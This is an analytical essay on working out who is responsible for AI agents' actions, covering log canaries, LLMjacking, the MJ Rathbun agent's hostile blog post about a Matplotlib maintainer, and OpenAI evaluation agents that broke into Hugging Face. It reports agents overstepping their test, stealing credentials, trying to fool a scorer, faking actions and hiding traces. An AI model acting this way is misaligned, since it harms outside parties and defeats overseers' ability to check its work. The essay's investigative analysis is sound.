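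Some operators use several providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a report of one person who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies, and the operator of an agent that attacked a software maintainer rotated between providers. Each provider can find only the content that its model received. If two providers each handled part of a marked conversation, one might receive five of the nine properties and the other four, so neither would reach the required six. Many harnesses resend the earlier conversation with every call, however, which would give both providers all nine. Asking more providers also produces more false matches. If five providers each had 10,000 active sessions, the expected number of false matches after two rounds would rise from 0.04 to 0.2.

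Stolen access is the most misleading case, because even a correct trace can lead to a victim. Attackers may steal the key to a company's provider account or use a model server its owner left open to the internet. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

In October 2026 the security firm Symantec reported on an attack agent designed to run on hijacked AI models. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their complete instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes instructions to look for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without approval. The owner of the hijacked model would pay for all this, while the operators would stay anonymous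 and avoid a ban from a provider. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, so the captured instructions show what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how often it succeeded.

Like a provider, Symantec could read everything the agent sent to the model, including definitions of about 74 tools. But it couldn't link them to an account, because people can use an open server without registering. The network address was also of limited use, because a second request, which carried a script for installing mining software, came from a different address the next day.

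Other firms have seen similar activity. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy servers to power offensive tools. In June, Sysdig observed an attacker running an automated hacking tool on an exposed model. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. According to Business Standard (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that ways of gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques it observed from a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

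That 16% is a share of techniques, not of agents, so it cannot serve as the base rate for stolen access. If that rate were one harmful agent in ten, the 94% from the two rounds would mean only about an 85% chance that the account's holder ran the agent.

Finding a stolen account is still useful. The provider can cancel the key, which interrupts the agent, and warn the company that has been paying for the agent's usage. The logs may also show where the thief connected from. Investigators can sometimes identify the thief by other means. Techzine reports that they traced one large LLMjacking operation to someone using the alias "Hecker", partly because that name appeared on its control panel and partly because it shared web infrastructure with a site that others had already accused of attacks.

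If an outsider hijacked the agent, the provider's log may contain the outsider's instructions, because the model had to process them. That record could help clear the account holder.

### Who may request a search

Under Chocron and colleagues' protocol, the provider would accept requests only from bodies it has authenticated, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or a company that runs internet infrastructure. The shopkeeper therefore could not send a canary to the provider herself. The provider would record each request and limit how many a body can make.

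Existing procedures do not suit this kind of request. OpenAI (2025) requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but the account is what the investigators are trying to identify. For civil lawsuits, OpenAI suggests supplying an email address and warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name or IP address alone.

But OpenAI has identified an account from the text of a conversation at least once. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an American investigation into websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The suspected administrator told an undercover agent about specific prompts he had given ChatGPT and the responses he had received. The government obtained a warrant for the account behind them, and OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considers a false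 match highly unlikely, because the request covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses.

Nobody had planted a marker in that case. The warrant shows that text from the suspect can also serve as the searchable signal, although Chocron and colleagues reason that the signal must come from the investigators. The shopkeeper already has the agent's messages, and the provider could search for them among the model's responses. This would fail if the harness reworded the messages before sending them, and the victim of a break-in may have no messages to search for. A planted code also has the advantage that the investigators know when the agent read it.

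A provider faces stricter rules when it discloses a customer's data to the government than when it suspends an account. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that American law requires the government to get a warrant for prompts and responses, and infers from the government's conduct that it probably agrees.

A search that starts from a piece of text also resembles a "reverse" warrant, in which the police start with data and look for the person it belongs to. The US Supreme Court considered one in *Chatrie* (29 June 2026). Police had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of a robbery, and Google narrowed the results in stages to three names. The court held that getting this information was a search under the Fourth Amendment, but left open whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal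 Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) adds that Justice Jackson would have ruled the search unlawful, because no judge supervised the narrowing and because Google and the police had too much discretion.

It is uncertain how courts will apply *Chatrie* to AI logs, but the choice between exact and semantic canaries could matter. A warrant for the account that received a random order number at 14:03 targets one suspect, much like the ChatGPT warrant. A warrant for every session with three of five writing patterns would cover about 150 innocent people in the example above, and someone would have to decide how to narrow the list. EFF urges AI companies to resist such bulk orders.

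The number of requests is also growing. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 (Pfefferkorn), 309 in the second half of 2025 (OpenAI) and 794 in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*). These numbers are small for such a widely used service, but Google's experience suggests that they could rise much further. Once Google began to comply with warrants for location data, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, and it eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. If AI providers responded to many more requests by keeping fewer logs, canaries would stop working too.

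### Safeguards against wrongful matches

Chocron and colleagues want the provider's abuse or legal staff to review a request before anyone acts on the result, and they want more matches to be required when a mistake would do more harm. Under the threshold formula from earlier, a temporary block was justified if the probability of guilt was above 20%. A single match at the stricter setting gives about 4%, so it would not justify even a block, though it could justify a second round. The 94% from two independent rounds would be enough for a block and might support a warrant application, but not enough to name the account's holder in public, because someone else may have stolen access to the account.

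The provider also has to guard against dishonest requests. A shop might report "abuse" to find out which competitor is running a price-comparison agent, or a harasser might pose as a victim to learn who is behind an account. The provider should ask for evidence of the harm and withhold the account holder's name from private parties unless a court orders disclosure.

The investigators must keep the canary secret until the provider has finished searching. Someone who recognised the made-up order number could send it to other people's agents and produce false matches under those people's accounts. The narrow search window limits this risk, because a search of logs up to 14:05 won't include a copy that another agent reads at 14:10.

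## A worked case: the agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The people who tried to find out who was behind the agent had its public activity and, six days later, an anonymous statement from someone who claimed to run it. They did not have a provider's logs to search.

### The rejected code

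The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the case.

He had found that swapping one function for another would make Matplotlib slightly faster. He described the change on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and marked it as a task for beginners instead of making it himself. An account named crabby-rathbun then submitted the change and reported that it cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

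Shambaugh closed the submission. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and he had meant the task to teach a newcomer. (The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having from anyone.)

The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and of hypocrisy because Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It used personal information it had found online and presented some invented details as fact. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it listed the commands it had used to look up his record and described the attack under the heading "Counterattack". It later apologised, but the hostile post stayed online and the agent kept submitting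 code to other projects.

Shambaugh first judged that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to do this. In his second post, he considered two possibilities. A person might have caused the attack, either by prompting it or by writing into the agent's settings that it should retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the agent might have arrived at the attack by itself. He had asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, but for days nobody did.

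### Evidence from before the operator appeared

The harness was easy to identify. On 12 February, Willison (2026) pointed out that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which are associated with OpenClaw. The name Rathbun fits too, since Mary Jane Rathbun was an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. But either a person or a model could have picked both, so they reveal little about the owner.

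Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to do it. Using a fuller set of GitHub data, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hostile post appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

Shambaugh called the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, because a person would have had to sleep. But like the timing methods used on Moltbook, it provides little evidence of who chose the act. The owner could have sent the agent one message in the eighth hour, and the GitHub record would look the same, because it includes only what the account did there.

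He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but gave the result little weight as evidence of where its owner lived. Much of the activity responded to other people, so the peaks probably reflected when GitHub's American users were awake.

The agent's speed also doesn't show that it decided on the attack itself. Rathbun says the whole sequence, from submitting the code to publishing the attack, took two hours. Shambaugh argues that nobody could have done the research and written two posts of about 1,000 words by hand so quickly. He is probably right, but a person using a chatbot could have done it, and an owner could have ordered the attack in a few seconds. The posts' headings, bold type and many dashes suggest that a model wrote the text, but not that a model decided to write it.

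The second post's list of technical mishaps is a better clue. The agent could not find a program and had to type its full location, it posted a broken link and had to replace it, and it saved the attack in two different folders. Software that works through a command line often has such problems. Someone copying text from a chat window would not have had them and would probably not have thought to invent them. The mishaps are therefore evidence that an agent really was involved, though an agent under orders would have had the same problems.

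The agent's remarks about its operator were confused. In a comment on GitHub, it argued that the operator was not to blame, because the advice to "work out issues with maintainers" and not waste tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on arguments had come only after the incident. But it named the operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was the agent itself. Shambaugh put little weight on the comment, which seems right, since a model can easily produce a plausible history of its own deployment.

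Press reports could also mislead anyone trying to reconstruct the events. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the case with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site later withdrew the article.

Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible way to test whether someone controls an account, but it cannot verify anything else they say.

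### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so its writer could evidently publish there.

The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in OpenClaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, kept apart from the operator's own files) and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

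The operator gave the agent general instructions to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to check GitHub for mentions on a schedule and to blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. The operator could then read the blog instead of exchanging messages with the agent.

Shambaugh quotes the operator as denying that they ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. The operator claimed to have sent only replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator supposedly replied only "you should act more professional".

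The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It opened with a description of the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" It also included instructions to have strong opinions, to push back when people tried to bully it, and to champion free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file contained no order to attack anyone and, as Shambaugh notes, none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

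Unlike the agent's posts, the operator's statement rambled, had spelling mistakes, and used curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. Shambaugh infers that a person wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. That is plausible, although an agent could produce curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes if asked.

The statement does not fully match the earlier evidence. The agent had mentioned two pieces of advice from its operator, about working things out with maintainers and not wasting tokens, but the operator recalled only a remark about acting more professionally. The agent may have embellished that remark, or the operator may have left something out. One sentence in the denial even reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which would be an admission, but the sentences around it suggest that the operator forgot the word "not".

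### Rebuilding Shambaugh's odds

After reading the statement, Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations:

- **75%:** the agent acted autonomously, and its operator did not order, review or approve the post.
- **20%:** the operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it.
- **5%:** there was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot to write it.

Shambaugh lists evidence for each explanation but does not show how he got from it to the odds. Bayes' rule is one way to reconstruct them. The table below gives the probability of each clue under each explanation. These percentages are illustrative guesses, not Shambaugh's figures or measurements.

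| Clue | Autonomous agent | Directed agent | Person posing as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular activity, day and night, for 59 hours | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Long posts in an AI style within two hours | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| An apology and no second attack | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Someone comes forward as the operator and denies ordering the post | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| The configuration file helps to explain the post | 60% | 50% | 50% |

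Multiplying the first three rows gives 0.324 for an autonomous agent, 0.216 for a directed one and 0.015 for a person posing as an agent. If the three explanations start out equally likely, dividing each product by their total gives probabilities of 58%, 39% and 3%, roughly what an observer might have estimated before the operator appeared. Including the last two rows changes the probabilities to 72%, 27% and 1%.

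This is close to Shambaugh's estimate, but the agreement proves little because other reasonable guesses would give other results. The table is more useful for showing which clues matter. The 59 hours of activity are 12 times as likely with an autonomous agent as with a person posing as one, so they nearly rule out an impostor. But they are just as likely with a directed agent as with an autonomous one. All the evidence for an autonomous agent over a directed one comes from the last three rows, whose likelihood ratios of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2 multiply to only 2.7.

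Several other clues barely help to distinguish the three explanations. Under all three, the posts would differ from the operator's own prose, as long as the impostor used a chatbot. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. That could have given the operator a financial motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers more likely created it, and they could have done so whoever was behind the post.

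Even the apology may deserve less weight than the table gives it. Shambaugh reasons that a troll would not have apologised, and that the operator would have taken the hostile post down if they had been watching. But the operator says the agent reported the bad reaction and received a reply, so the operator knew something was wrong and left the post up. The agent may also have apologised because it was told to act more professionally. Without the apology's row in the table, the probability that the agent acted autonomously falls from 72% to about 63%.

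The result also depends on the starting odds. Shambaugh counts the lack of any earlier attack of this type as evidence for a human impostor. That absence is better treated as a reason to think autonomous attacks are rare, which supports the directed explanation as much as the impostor one. If direction starts three times as likely as autonomy, the same five clues put the probability of autonomy at about 47%.

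Shambaugh also cites an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. That figure appears to be Li's 54.8%, which measures irregular timing rather than how common impostors are, so we can't use it as the base rate here.

The 75% also depends on how one distinguishes autonomy from direction. In his second post, Shambaugh put an instruction to retaliate in the agent's settings in the same category as a direct human order. In his fourth, he counted the act as autonomous even if the operator had deliberately written a combative personality file. That fits the definition of an autonomous act used here, because "push back when necessary" is a general instruction. Someone who considers that instruction close to an order would move part of the 75% into the second category.

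### How far to believe the operator

The operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack, whether or not the denial was true. The fourth row of the table gives the probability that an operator both comes forward and denies responsibility. If the operator did not order the post, the 30% could be a one-in-three chance of coming forward multiplied by a 90% chance of then denying responsibility. If the operator did order it, the 20% could be a one-in-four chance multiplied by an 80% chance. On these figures, the denial alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise an even chance of autonomy to only 53%.

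The operator also admitted some unflattering things, such as telling the agent to respond without asking first. Such admissions are usually credible, but an anonymous speaker has little to lose, and admitting carelessness may help the operator avoid an accusation of malice.

Nor would short messages rule out an order. "Write a post calling him out" is six words long, well within the operator's stated range.

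The configuration file comes from the same source, which limits what it adds. Shambaugh notes that the operator's copy matches one the agent posted, apart from several missing lines at the end. But the operator controlled the agent and could publish on its blog, so the two copies are not independent. An operator who had ordered the attack could have written a file afterwards to explain it.

Some readers thought the statement weakened the case for autonomy. A commenter on Hacker News argued that if a person wrote the statement, a person had been able to post on the agent's blog all along. Shambaugh said in the same discussion that the behaviour was "minimally prompted" if one took the statement at face value.

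### The demand to see the prompts

The sceptics go further and doubt that the agent acted autonomously. Under *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a short blog post that drew attention to the case, a reader, Daniel Feenberg, commented that nobody can know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt", and that he saw no evidence it had acted without supervision. In an earlier Hacker News discussion (2026), a commenter thought it much more likely that a person had used a bot to write the code and the posts but had been involved at every step.

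Évelyne, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, suggested a motive for such a person. She found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and imagined an operator who had been role-playing as the agent and took the rejection personally. A detailed comparison of the posts could help examine this, but even a clear difference would be only modest evidence, because a model's tone can also change when its subject changes from code to a quarrel.

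Feenberg is right that the public evidence cannot settle the matter. The operator's messages to the agent in the first eight hours would be far more informative than anything on GitHub if they were complete and genuine, but an operator could edit a transcript before publishing it. The providers' logs would be harder to fake, but investigators would need them from every provider the operator used.

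There is still some evidence of autonomy, although a likelihood ratio of 2.7 is weak. The sceptics' alternative needs evidence too. Another reader of Schneier's blog, Winter, replied that people with experience of OpenClaw consider an unprompted attack technically possible. This counters the claim that no agent could have done this, but it does not show that this one did.

Feenberg also holds that the human is responsible whether or not the agent acted autonomously, and for some purposes the distinction does matter little. Shambaugh's first two explanations add up to 95%, so it is very likely that somebody was running an agent. That could support a complaint about negligent supervision, if the complainant knew whom to name. An accusation that the operator ordered the attack would rest on an explanation that Shambaugh considers 20% likely.

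### Who wrote the combative lines

The operator's statement made their role much clearer but did not reveal who they were. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, and kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

It is also unclear how the agent got its personality. OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is, so either the operator or the agent could have written a combative line. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent changed or added others.

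The operator claimed not to know when two of the most relevant lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added to the file. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator assumed that some of the changes came from the agent's early use of Moltbook. One Hacker News commenter thought this sounded like an excuse, and complained that someone running a "social experiment" had not even kept track of changes to the agent's configuration.

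Both lines contain small signs of a human writer. The one about free speech misspells "amendment", which Shambaugh lists among the signs of a human voice. The other has curly apostrophes in the copy of the file that Shambaugh published, whereas every other apostrophe in the file is straight. By the reasoning he applied to the operator's statement, somebody may have pasted that line in from elsewhere. (This clue is easy to lose. The copy in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) has straight apostrophes throughout.)

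These signs slightly favour the operator as the author of the two lines. Some models produce curly apostrophes too, and the agent could have copied a misspelled sentence from Moltbook or from one of the operator's messages. The file also told the agent to inform its user of any changes. If it did, the operator should have heard about the new lines, but an operator who replied in five to ten words may not have paid attention.

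Dated copies of the file would show when each line appeared and might show whether the agent or a person had added it. Shambaugh had asked for that history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

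## Intrusions by AI agents: what investigators inferred and what records showed

Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity to work from. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had much more evidence when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, because it could recover over 17,000 of their actions. But it did not know whose agents they were until four days after it disclosed the intrusion, when OpenAI compared its own records with Hugging Face's.

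### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Somebody had uploaded a dataset built to make the machine that processed it run the intruder's commands. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked computers) over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "autonomous agent framework" that seemed to be built on a harness for security research. The framework ran from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and received its commands through public web services. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

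The company did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Either way, it wrote, the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". Press coverage followed this description. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, published on 20 July 2026, named no suspect. An expert quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* compared the intruder to a tireless burglar who tries a thousand door handles at once.

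Both guesses about the model were sensible but wrong. A developer was testing its own models with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and the models had escaped from the test. Investigators in July could easily have left this explanation off their list of hypotheses, because nothing on this scale had happened before. The table compares it with two more familiar explanations, using rough ratings made with hindsight.

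| Observation | Criminal gang | Government spies | Developer's test gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials, movement between clusters | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Thousands of automated actions in a weekend | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| No tampering with public models or software | Less expected | Expected | Expected |
| Theft of a private benchmark of AI hacking skills | Less expected | Less expected | Expected |
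| Searches of staff messages for details of an AI evaluation | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

The evidence in the first three rows was public on 16 July, but it hardly helps to distinguish spies from a runaway test. The last two rows would have helped a lot, but their contents came out later. OpenAI described the theft of the benchmark in a technical report on 26 August. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public information, described the searches of Hugging Face's internal messaging system, Slack.

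Hugging Face eventually inferred the agents' purpose from their conduct, but we can't tell whether it would have done so without OpenAI's earlier statement. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage from Hugging Face's technical timeline that describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on a test by stealing the solutions. Hugging Face published that timeline on 27 July, six days after OpenAI had said much the same.

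### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity on the company's internal research network. Agents in a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym were taking over parts of that network through Artifactory, a program that supplies them with software packages. OpenAI saw no link to the Hugging Face attack at the time, and the activity that set off the alarm had played no part in it.

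While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been storing files in someone's account at an outside storage service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI had found out that it was responsible by trying to report a problem, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls his favourite detail of the story.

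The matching credentials alone were weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The key to the storage account had also been public. The server's name could have meant that somebody had broken into OpenAI too and was using its server as a relay, as George used Karen's computer in Lin's example.

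The clues were also not independent, because the credentials were stored in that storage account and anyone who got into it might well have picked them up. Suppose an unrelated intruder had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the account, and half of such intruders took the credentials. The chance of both matches would then be 1 in 2,000. Treating the clues as independent, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, would give one in a million. The two matches are still strong evidence, and OpenAI could then check that evidence against its own records of what the agents had done.

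Those records had existed all along, but the confirmation came about ten days after the attack began, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Nobody at OpenAI had connected the agents' activity with a break-in at another company. A log search for a planted marker would have missed the agents if it covered only customers' accounts, because they were part of OpenAI's own research runs.

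By late July, most of the five questions had answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the work. Both ran inside OpenAI and on its behalf. The company had ordered them to hack, but only practice targets within the test, so the attack on Hugging Face was autonomous. It was still unclear whose interests the attack served.

### What the agents were after

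OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave each other notes through Artifactory. About 1,200 agents ended up on a shared message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack.

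METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the motive, saying that the attack seemed to be mainly about "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys".

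Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that other test runs stored at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their false belief about the scorer explains much of the attack, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check and the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

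Nobody at Hugging Face could have told from the intrusion whether the agents wanted the answers or wanted to understand the scorer, because either aim would lead an agent to break in and look for files about the test. The guarantee test of Ward and colleagues separates the two aims. An agent that attacks only to get the flag should have no reason to attack once it is certain to have it. These agents attacked even though they already had the flag, but only OpenAI's records showed that they had it.

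METR's finding has weaknesses too. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days on site, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had faked, although the fakes METR found were small tests. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI still described agents that were looking for solutions online. Both motives were probably present among the 700 agents, but METR's explanation better fits those that already had their flags.

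### A provider that named a suspect

In November 2025 Anthropic held the records of an intrusion campaign and had to work out which outsider was behind it. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the article's subheading, the agent infiltrated 30 organisations, but Anthropic itself reported only that the hackers tried about 30 targets and succeeded against a small number.

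As the provider, Anthropic could read what the operators had typed. By its account, they told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in.

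The log of prompts is excellent evidence that a person directed the campaign, far better than anything available in Shambaugh's case. However, Anthropic noted that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so a log can record break-ins that never happened. The prompts also can't show which government, if any, was paying the person who wrote them. For that, Anthropic needed other evidence, such as network addresses, payment details or links to earlier operations.

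Anthropic published very little of the evidence for its attribution, though it expressed high confidence in it. It said the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. That list fits state espionage, but also a criminal group that sells access to the networks it breaks into. Critics in the security industry complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the addresses, file signatures and other technical traces that let defenders check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. Without those traces, other firms could not compare the campaign with the groups they already track. Some critics also suspected that the report was marketing, because it made Anthropic's model look powerful.

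Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold such details, which can reveal how a provider detects abuse or who the victims were. It may well be right about the link to the Chinese state, but readers who accept that link are trusting Anthropic's judgement. The link between OpenAI and Hugging Face, by contrast, is supported by matching evidence from two companies with different interests.

### Hostile conduct without a hostile principal

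The two intrusions would have looked much alike to the victims. In both, software worked faster than any person could, stole credentials and searched for valuable data. A government's hackers were apparently behind one, while the other came from a company that wanted to measure its models' skills and did not want to attack anyone.

It is natural to infer from a break-in that an enemy was behind it, and this used to be a safe assumption because software seldom broke into a company by itself. An AI agent, however, may be nearly as likely to break in when its principal is careless as when its principal is hostile, in which case the break-in has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the base rate, for which nobody has a reliable figure. Investigators could reasonably ignore the possibility of an escaped test if it explained one AI-run intrusion in 500,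 but not if it explained one in ten.

There had been a sign before the intrusion that the rate might be higher than people assumed. On 26 May, during unrelated work, other OpenAI agents had found six Hugging Face access tokens that the owners had accidentally exposed. The agents used them to create a repository and then a small relay for web traffic. This would have looked like ordinary account theft to anyone at Hugging Face who noticed.

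An intruder's behavior can help a little in identifying whom it acts for. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It had made potentially destructive requests to cloud services only as dry runs, which test whether a command would work without carrying it out. This counts against sabotage and extortion, but a careful spy would do the same. Other details can mislead. The outside investigators found that an agent had labelled stolen credentials and server resources "LOOT" and that agents had tried to remove traces of their work. A jury would probably take both as signs of a criminal. But in the transcripts METR studied, agents that wanted to hide their actions were always trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

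### Skill, language and working hours

Investigators have traditionally looked at how skilled an intruder is, what language they write in and when they work. AI agents make each of these clues less useful.

An intruder's skill used to be evidence of money and staff, and one who used several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) was probably a government or a very well-funded gang. The agents at Hugging Face found and combined zero-days themselves. Their skill was a clue to the model but little evidence about the person using it, who might be an amateur with access to a good model.

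Language mistakes once revealed where a hacker had grown up. A model can write fluent English or Russian for a hacker who isn't a native speaker, so the absence of mistakes is now only weak evidence of the hacker's origin.

Hours of activity are also becoming less useful as evidence. A human team tends to be active in office hours and quiet on national holidays, which can suggest a time zone, but agents don't need to sleep. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend because of OpenAI's test schedule, though human intruders often choose weekends too, because fewer staff are watching. METR's charts show new batches of agents starting on 10 and 11 July, just before and during the attack. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. An investigator who saw only the break-in might have concluded that the hackers had found what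 they wanted or feared being caught.

Some of this evidence can still be informative when people direct the work. If a campaign's operators have to approve the main steps, their approvals may cluster in their waking hours even though the agents run all night. But probably only the provider can see which requests came from a person.

### Borrowed identities

Long before they had AI, hackers planted false flags, which are clues faked to make an attack look like somebody else's. In 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. The closest match was a hidden record of the tools used to build the program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this record did not fit the program's actual code and that somebody had forged it. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence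 officers with the attack.

That forgery took expertise, and a mistake exposed it. A language model that has read years of published reports on Lazarus can imitate the group's habits much more cheaply, down to its choice of file names and the wording of its comments. Even a modest increase in imitation does a lot of damage. Suppose that a group carries out 10% of the intrusions in some industry and leaves its usual traits in half of them. If 1% of everyone else's intrusions show the same traits, an intrusion that shows them is about 85% likely to be the group's:

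0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

If easy imitation raises that 1% to 5%, the probability falls to about 53%, although the group hasn't changed its behaviour. Investigators will therefore have to rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as payments, control of a server over several years, or a provider's records of who opened an account.

### Whether AI helps the investigator more

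Defenders have these tools too, and some evidence suggests they benefit a lot from them. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then had AI agents go through the whole log. It estimates that the agents did in hours what would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. METR's staff could not have read 70,000 messages and 1,300 transcripts in six days without such help.

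Agents also leave more evidence than careful human hackers do. They write messages to each other, save their tools in public places and repeat one another's mistakes. *Swarm traces*, written by outsiders, reconstructs much of the attack from what was still online two months later.

But these successes mostly concern what happened, and it is harder to establish who was responsible. Hugging Face had analysed its log by 16 July and still could not name the model, let alone the company. Better analysis of the same log might have raised the possibility of an AI test, but it could not have supplied the evidence that OpenAI held. AI will probably help more with attribution when it searches across organisations, for example by detecting that two companies are replacing the same stolen credentials in the same week.

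AI analysis also introduces errors. METR found several cases where its AI classifier had failed to detect that an agent had faked its actions, including some involving the agent that started the message board.

### Responsibility when nobody gave the order

After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed it had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement, and that the case would probably raise questions about liability. American law offers two obvious routes to liability, which depend on different facts about the principal.

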